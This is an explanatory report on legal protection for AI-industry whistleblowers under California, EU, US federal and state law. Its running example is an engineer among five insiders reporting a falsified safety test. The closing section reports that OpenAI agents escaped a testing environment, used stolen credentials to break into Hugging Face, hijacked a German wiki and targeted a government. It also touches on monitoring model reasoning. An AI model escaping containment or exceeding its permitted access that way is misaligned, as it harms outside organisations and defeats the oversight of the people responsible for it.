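California's legislature also passed a bill in 2026, SB 947, that could limit how employers search for whistleblowers. In mid-September it was awaiting the governor's decision. The bill would bar an employer from using an automated system to predict that a worker will exercise legal rights and then punishing the worker for it, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The ban might cover a company that used a language model to identify the employee most likely to become a whistleblower, but it would not apply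 to a manager who guessed without software.

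## The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

SB 53 protects employees who report danger only if they hold certain jobs. European law protects almost anyone who reports wrongdoing they learned of through work, but the wrongdoing generally has to involve a breach of EU law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each of the 27 member states must write into its own law. An engineer in Paris therefore relies on French law, which should protect her at least as much as the Directive requires.

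The Directive's wide reach is useful when a company has few insiders, because it protects nearly all of them if they report. Its ability to conceal a whistleblower's identity in such a small group is much more doubtful.

### Who can report, and what

The Directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a contractor or supplier. It also covers former staff and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It therefore covers contractors, whom California's SB 53 leaves out, and anyone who loses a job when a company automates a project.

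The ban on retaliation also protects people around the reporter, including colleagues and relatives who could suffer for the report at work, and "facilitators", who help with a report in a work setting. If the engineer asks one of the other four insiders to check her reading of the failed test as she prepares her report, the Directive would probably treat that colleague as a facilitator. An employer who suspects the wrong member of the group and dismisses that person may also have broken the law.

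The engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. Her motives are irrelevant, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), a review of the national laws, points out. She can report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one, so she doesn't have to wait until the company releases the model. A company can also commit a breach by defeating the purpose of a rule while obeying its letter. The Directive does not protect her if she reports a danger that she knows breaches neither the letter nor the purpose of a rule.

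### What the AI Act added

The Directive lists the areas of law it covers, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection, and AI is not among them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Before then, someone at an AI company had to fit a report into one of the listed areas. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act was a product safety law, but an employee would have had to test that argument in court.

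On the same day, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document certain information and supply it to the authorities. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

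If the engineer's company gave the AI Office the false test result, or did nothing about the danger the test revealed, she would have good grounds to suspect a breach. A danger serious enough for SB 53 would often raise doubts about whether the company had met these duties, so the lack of separate protection for reports of danger matters less than it first appears. But if the company documented the failure honestly and took precautions that met the Act's requirements, she might have no breach to report, even if all five insiders thought the precautions were useless.

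It is less clear how the Act applies to a model that never leaves the company. Santeri Koivula and Karl Koch wrote a guide to the Directive for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They consider it uncertain whether a report about risks arising only from internal use would qualify for protection. The question became urgent in October 2026, when *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached.

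Outsiders cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally, so regulators depend most on insiders in these cases. An employee might be protected even if the lawyers who favour a narrow reading are right, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applied. A genuine dispute among lawyers would help her show that she had such grounds.

Secret government work is a larger gap. The Directive does not override laws that protect classified information, or member states' responsibility for national security. The European Commission found problems in the way about half of the member states had handled these exceptions. Some excluded all information related to national security, even in areas the Directive covers. An AI company's defence projects are among those most likely to have only a handful of insiders.

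### Reporting inside, outside and in public

The engineer can use her company's internal channel or go straight to a public authority. Member states must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but they cannot require it. Whoever receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days, follow it up diligently and, within three months, tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do. A public authority can take up to six months if it has good reason. A regulator that read her letter and never replied would normally break the law, although one that investigated and decided to do nothing might not.

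The Directive protects people who go public only in three situations:

- The person has already reported to an authority, with or without trying the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

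A member of a small group may find it easier to meet the third condition. The engineer has good reason to fear retaliation if the authority's first question would reveal to the company who had spoken. Five people can also agree to delete a test log more easily than five hundred can. But a newspaper story would expose her at least as much as a regulator's question. The exception might help her win a lawsuit over retaliation without making the retaliation any less likely.

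### Contracts and the burden of proof

Under the Directive, retaliation includes threats and attempts as well as dismissal. Its examples include bad references, industry-wide blacklisting and financial loss. A court could easily find financial loss if a company excluded an engineer from a share sale because she had reported a breach.

She would not be liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing trade secrets if she met the Directive's conditions and reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The Directive does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account. No contract, company policy, or agreement to arbitrate future disputes can waive or limit her rights, so Luskin's worry that arbitration could weaken SB 53 should not arise here.

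If the company dismisses her, she has to prove only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the company proves it had "duly justified grounds". In California, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal.

The Directive's presumption of retaliation could help an anonymous reporter a great deal, because the text doesn't require her to prove that the company knew who she was. But the Directive doesn't hold the company's rebuttal to a standard as demanding as California's "clear and convincing evidence". The presumption also covers only the "reporting person", so a colleague who was mistaken for the reporter and dismissed might have to prove the reason for the dismissal.

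### The 50-worker threshold

Article 8 of the Whistleblower Directive requires private employers to set up an internal channel only if they have 50 or more workers. Revenue, computing power and AI agents do not count toward this threshold. A developer that automated its work and went from 60 employees to 45 would no longer have to provide a secure channel, appoint an impartial person to follow up on reports or answer them by a deadline, even if its models had become more dangerous.

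The threshold has two main exceptions. It does not apply to businesses covered by the EU laws on financial services and money laundering listed in the Directive's annex, or to those covered by certain other laws with their own reporting rules. The annex includes the EU's regulation on crypto-assets, so a five-person crypto business within its scope must have a reporting channel. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act but creates no similar exception for AI companies, so a five-person AI developer does not need a channel.

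A member state can also require reporting channels at smaller employers after assessing the risks of their activities, particularly to the environment and public health. It must give the European Commission its reasons. A government worried about small, highly automated AI developers could therefore extend the requirement to those in its own country without waiting for EU law to change.

The threshold applies to each legal entity. The European Commission objected when a few member states let corporate groups run a single channel for all their companies, because staff should have one close at hand. But counting each company separately puts a subsidiary with five workers below the threshold, even if its parent employs thousands. A large developer could put a sensitive project in such a subsidiary without having to give it its own channel.

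The lack of an internal channel can matter even in a company so small that everyone shares an office, because the Directive protects internal reports made through "the internal reporting channels and procedures provided for in this Chapter". Without such a channel, the engineer will probably talk to her manager, and it is unclear whether the Directive protects that conversation. National law may offer more protection. She can avoid the doubt by reporting directly to a public authority, because the ban on retaliation and the presumption in her favour apply whatever the size of her employer.

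### Can an authority investigate without exposing its source?

Article 16 of the Directive forbids anyone handling a report from revealing the reporter's identity to anyone except authorised staff without her explicit consent. This also applies to any other information from which her identity could be deduced, directly or indirectly. In a large company, this might mean leaving out her job title or the date of a meeting, but in a group of five, what she reported may be enough to identify her.

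Suppose only five people knew about the failed test, and one of them is the manager who ordered the false result. The authority wants to see the test log without letting him find out that one of the other four has spoken.

The more likely the authority was to ask a question anyway, the less the question reveals about whether someone has reported. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the four has reported, and that a report would certainly lead the authority to ask for the log. If the authority would otherwise ask for such a log only 1% of the time, its request should raise his estimate to 92%, or 23% for each of the four. If it would have asked 10% of the time anyway, his estimate should rise to 53%. If it routinely asks every developer for the same logs, he learns nothing from the request, which makes this the safest kind of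 request.

The AI Office can do this through formal requests for information. It sent its first ones on 24 August 2026 to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It could similarly ask every developer for the full logs of its tests for dangerous capabilities. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has used a general request to protect a source.

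The approach could still fail if the company sent every log except the one for the failed test. The AI Office would know that a log was missing, but pointing this out would suggest that an insider had told it. The AI Office could instead rerun the test itself. If the model failed again, the office could rely on its own result and leave the engineer out of the case.

That works for facts about a model, which another tester can reproduce, but not for an instruction that the manager gave aloud in a meeting. If there is no written record, somebody who was there has to testify, and the manager knows who attended.

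Confidentiality also has limits once a case begins. An authority can reveal the engineer's identity in an investigation or court case if EU or national law requires it and the requirement is necessary and proportionate, including to protect the rights of the accused. It must normally warn her first and explain its reasons in writing. People accused of a breach have the right to a fair hearing and to see their file. If the authority has only her word and no documents, it may be unable to keep her out of that file.

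The Directive does not specify how small a group must be before information counts as identifying. An authority might decide that a one-in-four chance of identifying the engineer is low enough to ask its question. If it took a stricter view, it would need her consent before asking anything specific, and she would have to choose between staying hidden and having her report investigated. A whistleblower who was one of 5,000 insiders would rarely face that choice.

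Article 16 also does not expressly stop the manager from working out who reported. The Directive requires penalties for breaching confidentiality and for hindering reports, but it does not clearly ban the kind of search for which British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays.

### The AI Office's Whistleblower Tool

The AI Office launched a reporting channel, the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, in November 2025. AIWI calls it the first in the world to specialise in AI. It is open to people with a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose model, or to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's examples, which include former employees, self-employed collaborators and shareholders. Anyone else can complain about certain AI systems through a separate form,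 but must give a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

A whistleblower can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission says a secure inbox lets them follow their report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous. This avoids the main disadvantage of an unsigned letter, which is that the recipient cannot reply. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office undertakes to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should provide feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

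According to AIWI, only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI thinks these commitments are stronger than those of other EU-level channels but cannot verify how well they work in practice. AIWI advised the AI Office on the tool's policies, so its assessment is not wholly independent.

If the engineer reports anonymously, the AI Office may not realise that a particular detail would identify her. A question that would be harmless if a hundred people had seen the log could expose her if only five had. She could reduce this risk by using the inbox to tell the Office how many people knew and which questions would point to her.

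The tool also accepts reports that the Directive may not protect. The European Commission invites reports of "harmful practices" as well as violations of the AI Act. Someone fired for reporting a dangerous but plainly lawful practice might have no claim under the Directive, even if the AI Office had replied carefully to the report.

It is unclear how many people have used the tool. Neither the Commission's page about it nor the announcement that enforcement had begun gives any figures. The Directive requires member states to submit annual statistics on reports to national authorities, if those statistics are available centrally, but this requirement does not extend to the AI Office.

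### Staff in the United States

People outside the EU can use the tool, but the Directive does not protect most of them from retaliation by their employer. Koivula and Koch explain that EU law must govern the working relationship. The Directive therefore covers someone in the United States with an EU employment contract and someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract, whatever their citizenship. It does not cover an engineer in San Francisco with an ordinary American contract, however serious the breach she reports.

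The number of insiders also affects whether the Directive protects any of them. A company can easily staff a five-person project entirely in California, whether or not it means to avoid EU law. A project with 5,000 people would be much more likely to include someone in Paris or Dublin whom the Directive protects.

According to AIWI, the tool still offers an American engineer confidentiality, specialist knowledge and an authority with the power to act. If she is one of five insiders, confidentiality is probably less useful to her than the other two, because the company may be able to guess who she is anyway. AIWI compares her position to that of the many foreigners who report to the SEC. She might also qualify for the SEC's protection if the company had misled its shareholders, though that requires a separate procedure.

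She could even be worse off under American law for reporting to the EU's AI Office instead of California authorities. SB 53's list of recipients for reports of danger includes no foreign regulator, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets probably does not cover reports to the AI Office. If she uploaded the test log to the tool, her company might be able to sue her for revealing trade secrets, and she could not count on the Directive as a defence in an American court. AIWI sensibly advises people to consult a lawyer before using the tool.

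### National differences and the evaluation of the Directive

How well whistleblowers in the EU are protected depends on how well their own country has carried out the Directive. Every member state now has a whistleblower law, but none fully complies, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). Koivula and Koch warned that there may also be a delay before all the national laws reflect the addition of the AI Act to the Directive.

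One of the main differences between national laws is how they treat anonymous reports. The Directive protects anonymous reporters whose employer later identifies them, but it lets each country decide whether companies and authorities must accept such reports. The European Commission found in 2024 that about half of the national laws had rules on anonymous reports. Most of these required authorities, and in some cases companies, to accept the reports and follow them up. Elsewhere, an insider who wants to stay anonymous may have no guarantee that anyone will act on the report.

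The Commission also found faults that would particularly hurt a member of a small group. Several countries wrongly made people report internally first, which could mean reporting to the person they were accusing. Several required reporters to produce initial evidence of retaliation, although the Directive presumes retaliation, and one limited that presumption to two years. Several also failed to ensure that authorities warn reporters before revealing their identity. Some countries go further than the Directive in other ways, and a few protect reports of any breach of EU law.

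That review compared the national laws with the text of the Directive but did not examine how they worked in practice, because most were too new. Later studies by campaign groups are more useful on this point, though these groups favour stronger protection. Only half of EU countries had explicit whistleblower protections before the Directive, according to the Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026). Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* concluded from three reports published in early 2026 that the Directive had raised minimum standards but had not achieved what people hoped.

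The Commission is evaluating how the Directive has worked. Its report was due by December 2025, but the Commission was still collecting answers to a public questionnaire in April 2026, according to *A Critical Moment for Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026). The evaluation was still in progress in June, according to the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), which advises the EU's institutions. The evaluation must consider whether the Directive needs amending, so the Commission could propose that AI developers be required to have internal reporting channels however few people they employ.

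## The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the United States

European law does not protect most engineers in San Francisco, and federal law may not either. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Congress has protected reports about particular industries or kinds of wrongdoing, often after a scandal. The law protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions, for example, but AI workers have no equivalent protection.

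Federal employees are better protected because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers their reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law. But the act applies only to government staff, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Bullock and Arnold argue that new technology often develops faster than the law, and give the example of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether it was legal, new sites using slightly different technology had appeared.

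The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792 in the U.S. Senate, with companion bill H.R. 3460 in the House) would protect private-sector staff who report dangers from AI. It had not become law by early December 2026.

### What a stock-market listing changes

For now, the federal law most likely to help the engineer is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It protects staff of companies with publicly traded securities who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta already have this protection because Meta and DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, are listed. Anthropic has filed for a listing, and its staff will gain the protection once the company registers its shares.

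If a listed company told investors that its model had passed a safety test when it had failed, the engineer could reasonably suspect securities fraud, especially if the true result would have delayed an important release. But if the company told investors the truth and released the model anyway, she would probably have nothing to report under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act also would not protect her if she wrote to California's Attorney General, who is not a federal authority.

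A listing would also weaken the company's hold over her shares. Once any initial restrictions expired, she could sell her vested shares on the stock market, and the company could no longer punish her by excluding her from a private sale.

The early history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act shows the risk of narrow definitions. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. A listed developer therefore can't escape Sarbanes-Oxley simply by moving a five-person project into a subsidiary.

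Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. This provision applies to unlisted companies too, but Gitau and colleagues say few whistleblowing cases meet its conditions.

### What S. 1792 would cover

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. For instance, an engineer could report that too many people had access to a leading model's weights.

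The bill also protects reports of an "AI violation", which covers any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. The term also includes a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. In every case, the employee needs only a reasonable belief. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it might protect a report about a model that could help someone kill ten people.

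S. 1792 would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. It would apply to anyone who pays them for work, with no threshold for staff numbers, revenue or computing power. If five employees and ten contractors knew about the failed test, the bill would protect all fifteen, while SB 53 might protect only one or two. The bill would not cover an outside evaluator who tests the company's models without pay from the company.

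Whistleblowers could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report inside the company, to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believed had authority to deal with the problem. As with SB 53, the list does not include journalists. It also does not include an ordinary colleague whom the engineer asks to check her reading of the test.

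Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect employees who help a colleague report or who refuse to break the law. Refusal is particularly useful in a small group, because a manager with five staff may have nobody else to ask. Under the bill's current text, an engineer who refused to falsify a test result would have no clear protection unless she also reported the order.

### The "appropriately respond" problem

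The bill's wording on dangers is flawed because, read literally, it may not protect an employee who reports a danger promptly. Suppose the engineer tells her manager about the failed test an hour after it finishes. The company has not had time to respond, so it has not yet failed to respond appropriately, and her first report may be unprotected.

Gitau and colleagues consider the phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want to remove it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure. The bill's reasonable-belief standard makes this problem less serious, because she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But she needs to know something about the response to have a reasonable belief about it. If the company restricts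 that information to two executives, even someone among the five people who saw the test may not know what the company did.

### The Labor Department and the courts

An employee who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

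The bill takes its complaint procedure, including a burden of proof essentially the same as California's, from a law that protects airline workers. That burden could matter a great deal when the company has another explanation for its actions. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for an unrelated reason, which she denies.

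S. 1792 allows up to six years to file a lawsuit, but an employee must first complain to the Labor Department, and the airline procedure the bill borrows probably requires that complaint within 90 days. An engineer who spends four months looking for a lawyer could therefore lose her right to sue.

Under S. 1792, the Labor Department would have to notify everyone named in a complaint, including the employer, so a whistleblower could not bring a case anonymously. The bill also doesn't require companies to offer an anonymous channel, or require those who receive a report to keep the whistleblower's identity secret. If she is one of only five people who could see the conduct, the bill would therefore mostly help her after the company has identified her.

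### What would she get back?

If the engineer wins, the bill entitles her to her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including her legal costs.

Reinstating a whistleblower may do little for the public. If the company has given her work to AI agents by the time she wins, a judge could award her money for lost future earnings instead of the job, but the project would still have one fewer human witness. Even if the job still exists, the bill does not expressly restore her access to the test logs. The company could cite security and return her to the same grade and salary on a harmless project. She could argue that this was further retaliation, but she would need another case to prove it. When only five insiders can see the project, the loss of one person's access removes a fifth of the witnesses, whereas it would hardly matter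 among 5,000.

Reinstatement could still benefit her personally, because unvested shares normally continue to vest only while she works at the company. It would help most if it came quickly. The airline rules let the Labor Department order temporary reinstatement when it finds reasonable cause to believe her, though federal judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding injunctions like California's.

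The value of double back pay depends on what counts as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. An engineer with that pay who was out of work for two years would get about $2.2 million if the court counted everything, or between $960,000 and $1.25 million if it counted only cash. If she soon found another job at the same pay, she might get almost nothing, because courts normally subtract what an employee has earned in the meantime.

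By comparison, in the invented example used for OpenAI's exit agreements, an engineer with $20 million in vested shares might lose $8 million if the company stopped her from selling them. S. 1792 forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, which should help a former employee challenge such a restriction. She could claim the loss as compensatory damages. Gitau and colleagues think she could probably recover vested equity that the company had taken. They consider unvested equity much less certain, since one court recently held that stock options are not wages, and they want the bill to name equity explicitly.

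They also propose a civil penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, dismissing one whistleblower could cost $200 million. This penalty would suit small groups much better than the bill's current remedies, which cost a company little when it has only one or two victims to compensate.

### What works the same for five as for 5,000

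Some parts of the bill remain useful even when few people know about the conduct. The most useful may be the protection for reports to Congress, which SB 53 may not provide. The engineer could report to any member, so her company could not easily guess whom she would choose or build relationships with every possible recipient. A committee could demand the test logs and summon the other four insiders to testify under oath, which might corroborate her account. Members can also reveal in debate what they have learned, and the company cannot sue them for it, so a warning could reach the public even though the bill does not protect her if she talks to a newspaper.

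However, Congress has no duty to reply to the whistleblower, and if it asks about one log, the question could expose her just as a regulator's would.

The bill's ban on waivers would also work however few people could see the company's conduct. No contract or company policy could remove a whistleblower's rights or force her into private arbitration before she sought a remedy. But the bill would not punish a company for asking staff to sign an agreement that the ban makes void. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to copy the SEC's ban on impeding reports.

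They also point out that many AI workers depend on their employer for a visa. A lawsuit may not reassure an engineer who could lose the right to stay in the country and have to follow the case from abroad.

### The arguments over the bill

Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill in 2025 to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. In the letter, which Chuck Grassley's office quoted, they argued that employees and other insiders had consistently been among the first to warn about the risks of AI, often over conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal. Bullock and Arnold add that compliance would be easy, because a company would only have to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report. It would not have to delay a release, publish anything or follow a particular safety procedure.

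The bill is broad. Its definition of AI reaches far beyond frontier models, and "any violation" of federal law committed while using AI could include a warehouse's underpayment of staff through scheduling software. The text excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors, but this exclusion will not settle every case. The bill's breadth poses little risk to employers that don't retaliate, although they may have to defend more claims from people they dismissed for good reasons.

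Another worry is that employees could claim protection for reporting vague fears. The words "substantial and specific" should exclude most speculation, and courts have interpreted them for decades in cases about federal employees. Bullock and Arnold accept that, "for better or worse", the bill probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

On trade secrets, they reply that the bill protects reports only to officials and within the company, so nobody could use it to hand a training method to a competitor. This answers the fear of theft well, but the fear of leaks less completely. Any member of Congress may receive a report, and a detailed account of how to steal a model's weights would be dangerous in a badly protected inbox. But if nobody can safely report a security weakness, a thief may find it before it is fixed.

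The bill protects only a "lawful act", so it would not excuse hacking into a colleague's files or sending classified documents to someone who was not cleared to see them. An engineer on a secret defence project would have to report to someone with the right clearance. The word "lawful" might also leave an engineer unprotected when nothing she reveals is classified. Federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials, but only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law. If she gave a regulator confidential test logs about a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that she had misused its trade secrets and that her report was therefore not lawful. Congress could remove this doubt by extending the immunity to all reports that the bill protects.

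### Where the bill stands

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both versions as introduced in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress passes one every year.

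The AI Whistleblower Protection Act will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). This need not hurt the bill, since four of the seven Senate sponsors listed by BillTrack50 (2025) are Democrats.

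Broader AI bills may overtake the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which they developed from the same framework. The official summary in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions federal oversight of frontier AI but not whistleblowers.

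LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators were negotiating a safety bill in September, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Neither measure would by itself protect an employee who told the government that a model was unsafe. But a duty of care could help her indirectly by making some dangers that are now lawful a breach of federal law, which California's section 1102.5 already lets her report.

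Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Public debate about it has focused more on outside evaluators, the power to block models, and state law than on protecting staff.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, impose safety duties on large AI developers. The RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower chapter like SB 53's. But an engineer in either state can rely on that state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. The new duties therefore add to the violations she can report, even if the Acts have no protections of their own.

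Both general laws also cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Illinois has protected reports of such dangers since 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. An engineer in New York could therefore report a dangerous but lawful model without working in a safety role or showing that more than 50 people might die.

New York's law normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. In a small group, telling the employer could identify her at once. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy evidence. The exception for destroying evidence may be easier to use when only five people can delete a log, but she would risk a court later deciding that it didn't apply.

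### If federal law overrides the states

S. 1792 contains no clause overriding state law, so a Californian could use it alongside SB 53. The Great American AI Act draft would override, for three years, state laws on AI model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws.

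If a federal law overrode all of SB 53, covered employees would lose their protection for reporting catastrophic dangers, their anonymous channel and the temporary injunctions provided for in section 1107.1. California could argue that these provisions regulate employment rather than model development, but whether it succeeded would depend on the wording of the federal law.

General whistleblower laws would be more likely to survive, but they could become much less useful. Section 1102.5 protects the engineer when she reports that her company broke SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements. If Congress removed that ban without replacing it, the false test report might no longer break any law, and she would have only the protection she had before 2026. The general laws in New York and Illinois would lose less of their usefulness because they also protect reports of danger.

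A federal override of state law need not leave staff worse off. The Great American draft pairs it with federal transparency rules and whistleblower protections, which could help engineers in states that have neither. But the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $50 million. The transparency rules might therefore not cover a five-person start-up with a powerful model and few customers, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to it today.

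On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn that struck an override of state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Blackburn also sponsors S. 1792, while Obernolte, who introduced the House version with Ted Lieu, had led the push for the override. Supporters of whistleblower protection therefore disagree about whether to keep the state laws, and a deal between them could trade those laws for federal whistleblower protection.

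## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say it punished them for speaking up about safety or working closely with outside experts. Korbak's job included giving information to METR, the outside evaluator investigating one of OpenAI's accidents. No American whistleblower law clearly protects an employee who gives an evaluator more information than the company allows.

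### From the Hugging Face attack to the dismissals

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, the attack over which California later sued the company. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records for six days. Their report, published in late August, showed how large the attack had been and how badly the agents had behaved. The two organisations called their investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

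More incidents came to light in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The company reportedly knew about this for months but did not disclose it until independent researchers revealed it. Its agents had also targeted the Australian government twice. In the week of the dismissals, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

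These incidents increased the pressure for outside checks. On 12 September, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), reports that one of the accord's four commitments was that companies would partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means an employee or evaluator could not enforce them in court.

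According to Koch, who founded AIWI, OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after Brockman signed the accord. Koch argues that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. The timing looks bad, but the dismissals did not necessarily break the accord, because a company can accept an evaluator without letting each employee decide what the evaluator sees.

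The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that the first version of the article named nobody and that the newspaper later added the three names from anonymous sources. The researchers say they did not give the story to the press.

### The researchers' accounts

Korbak had studied why it was becoming harder to monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it should not do. Korbak was also METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over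 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody put this reason in writing or told him which communication was at fault.

Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was trying to persuade AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any.

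Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. She says the company dismissed her for opening an executive's e-mail. In her account, OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She says the executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

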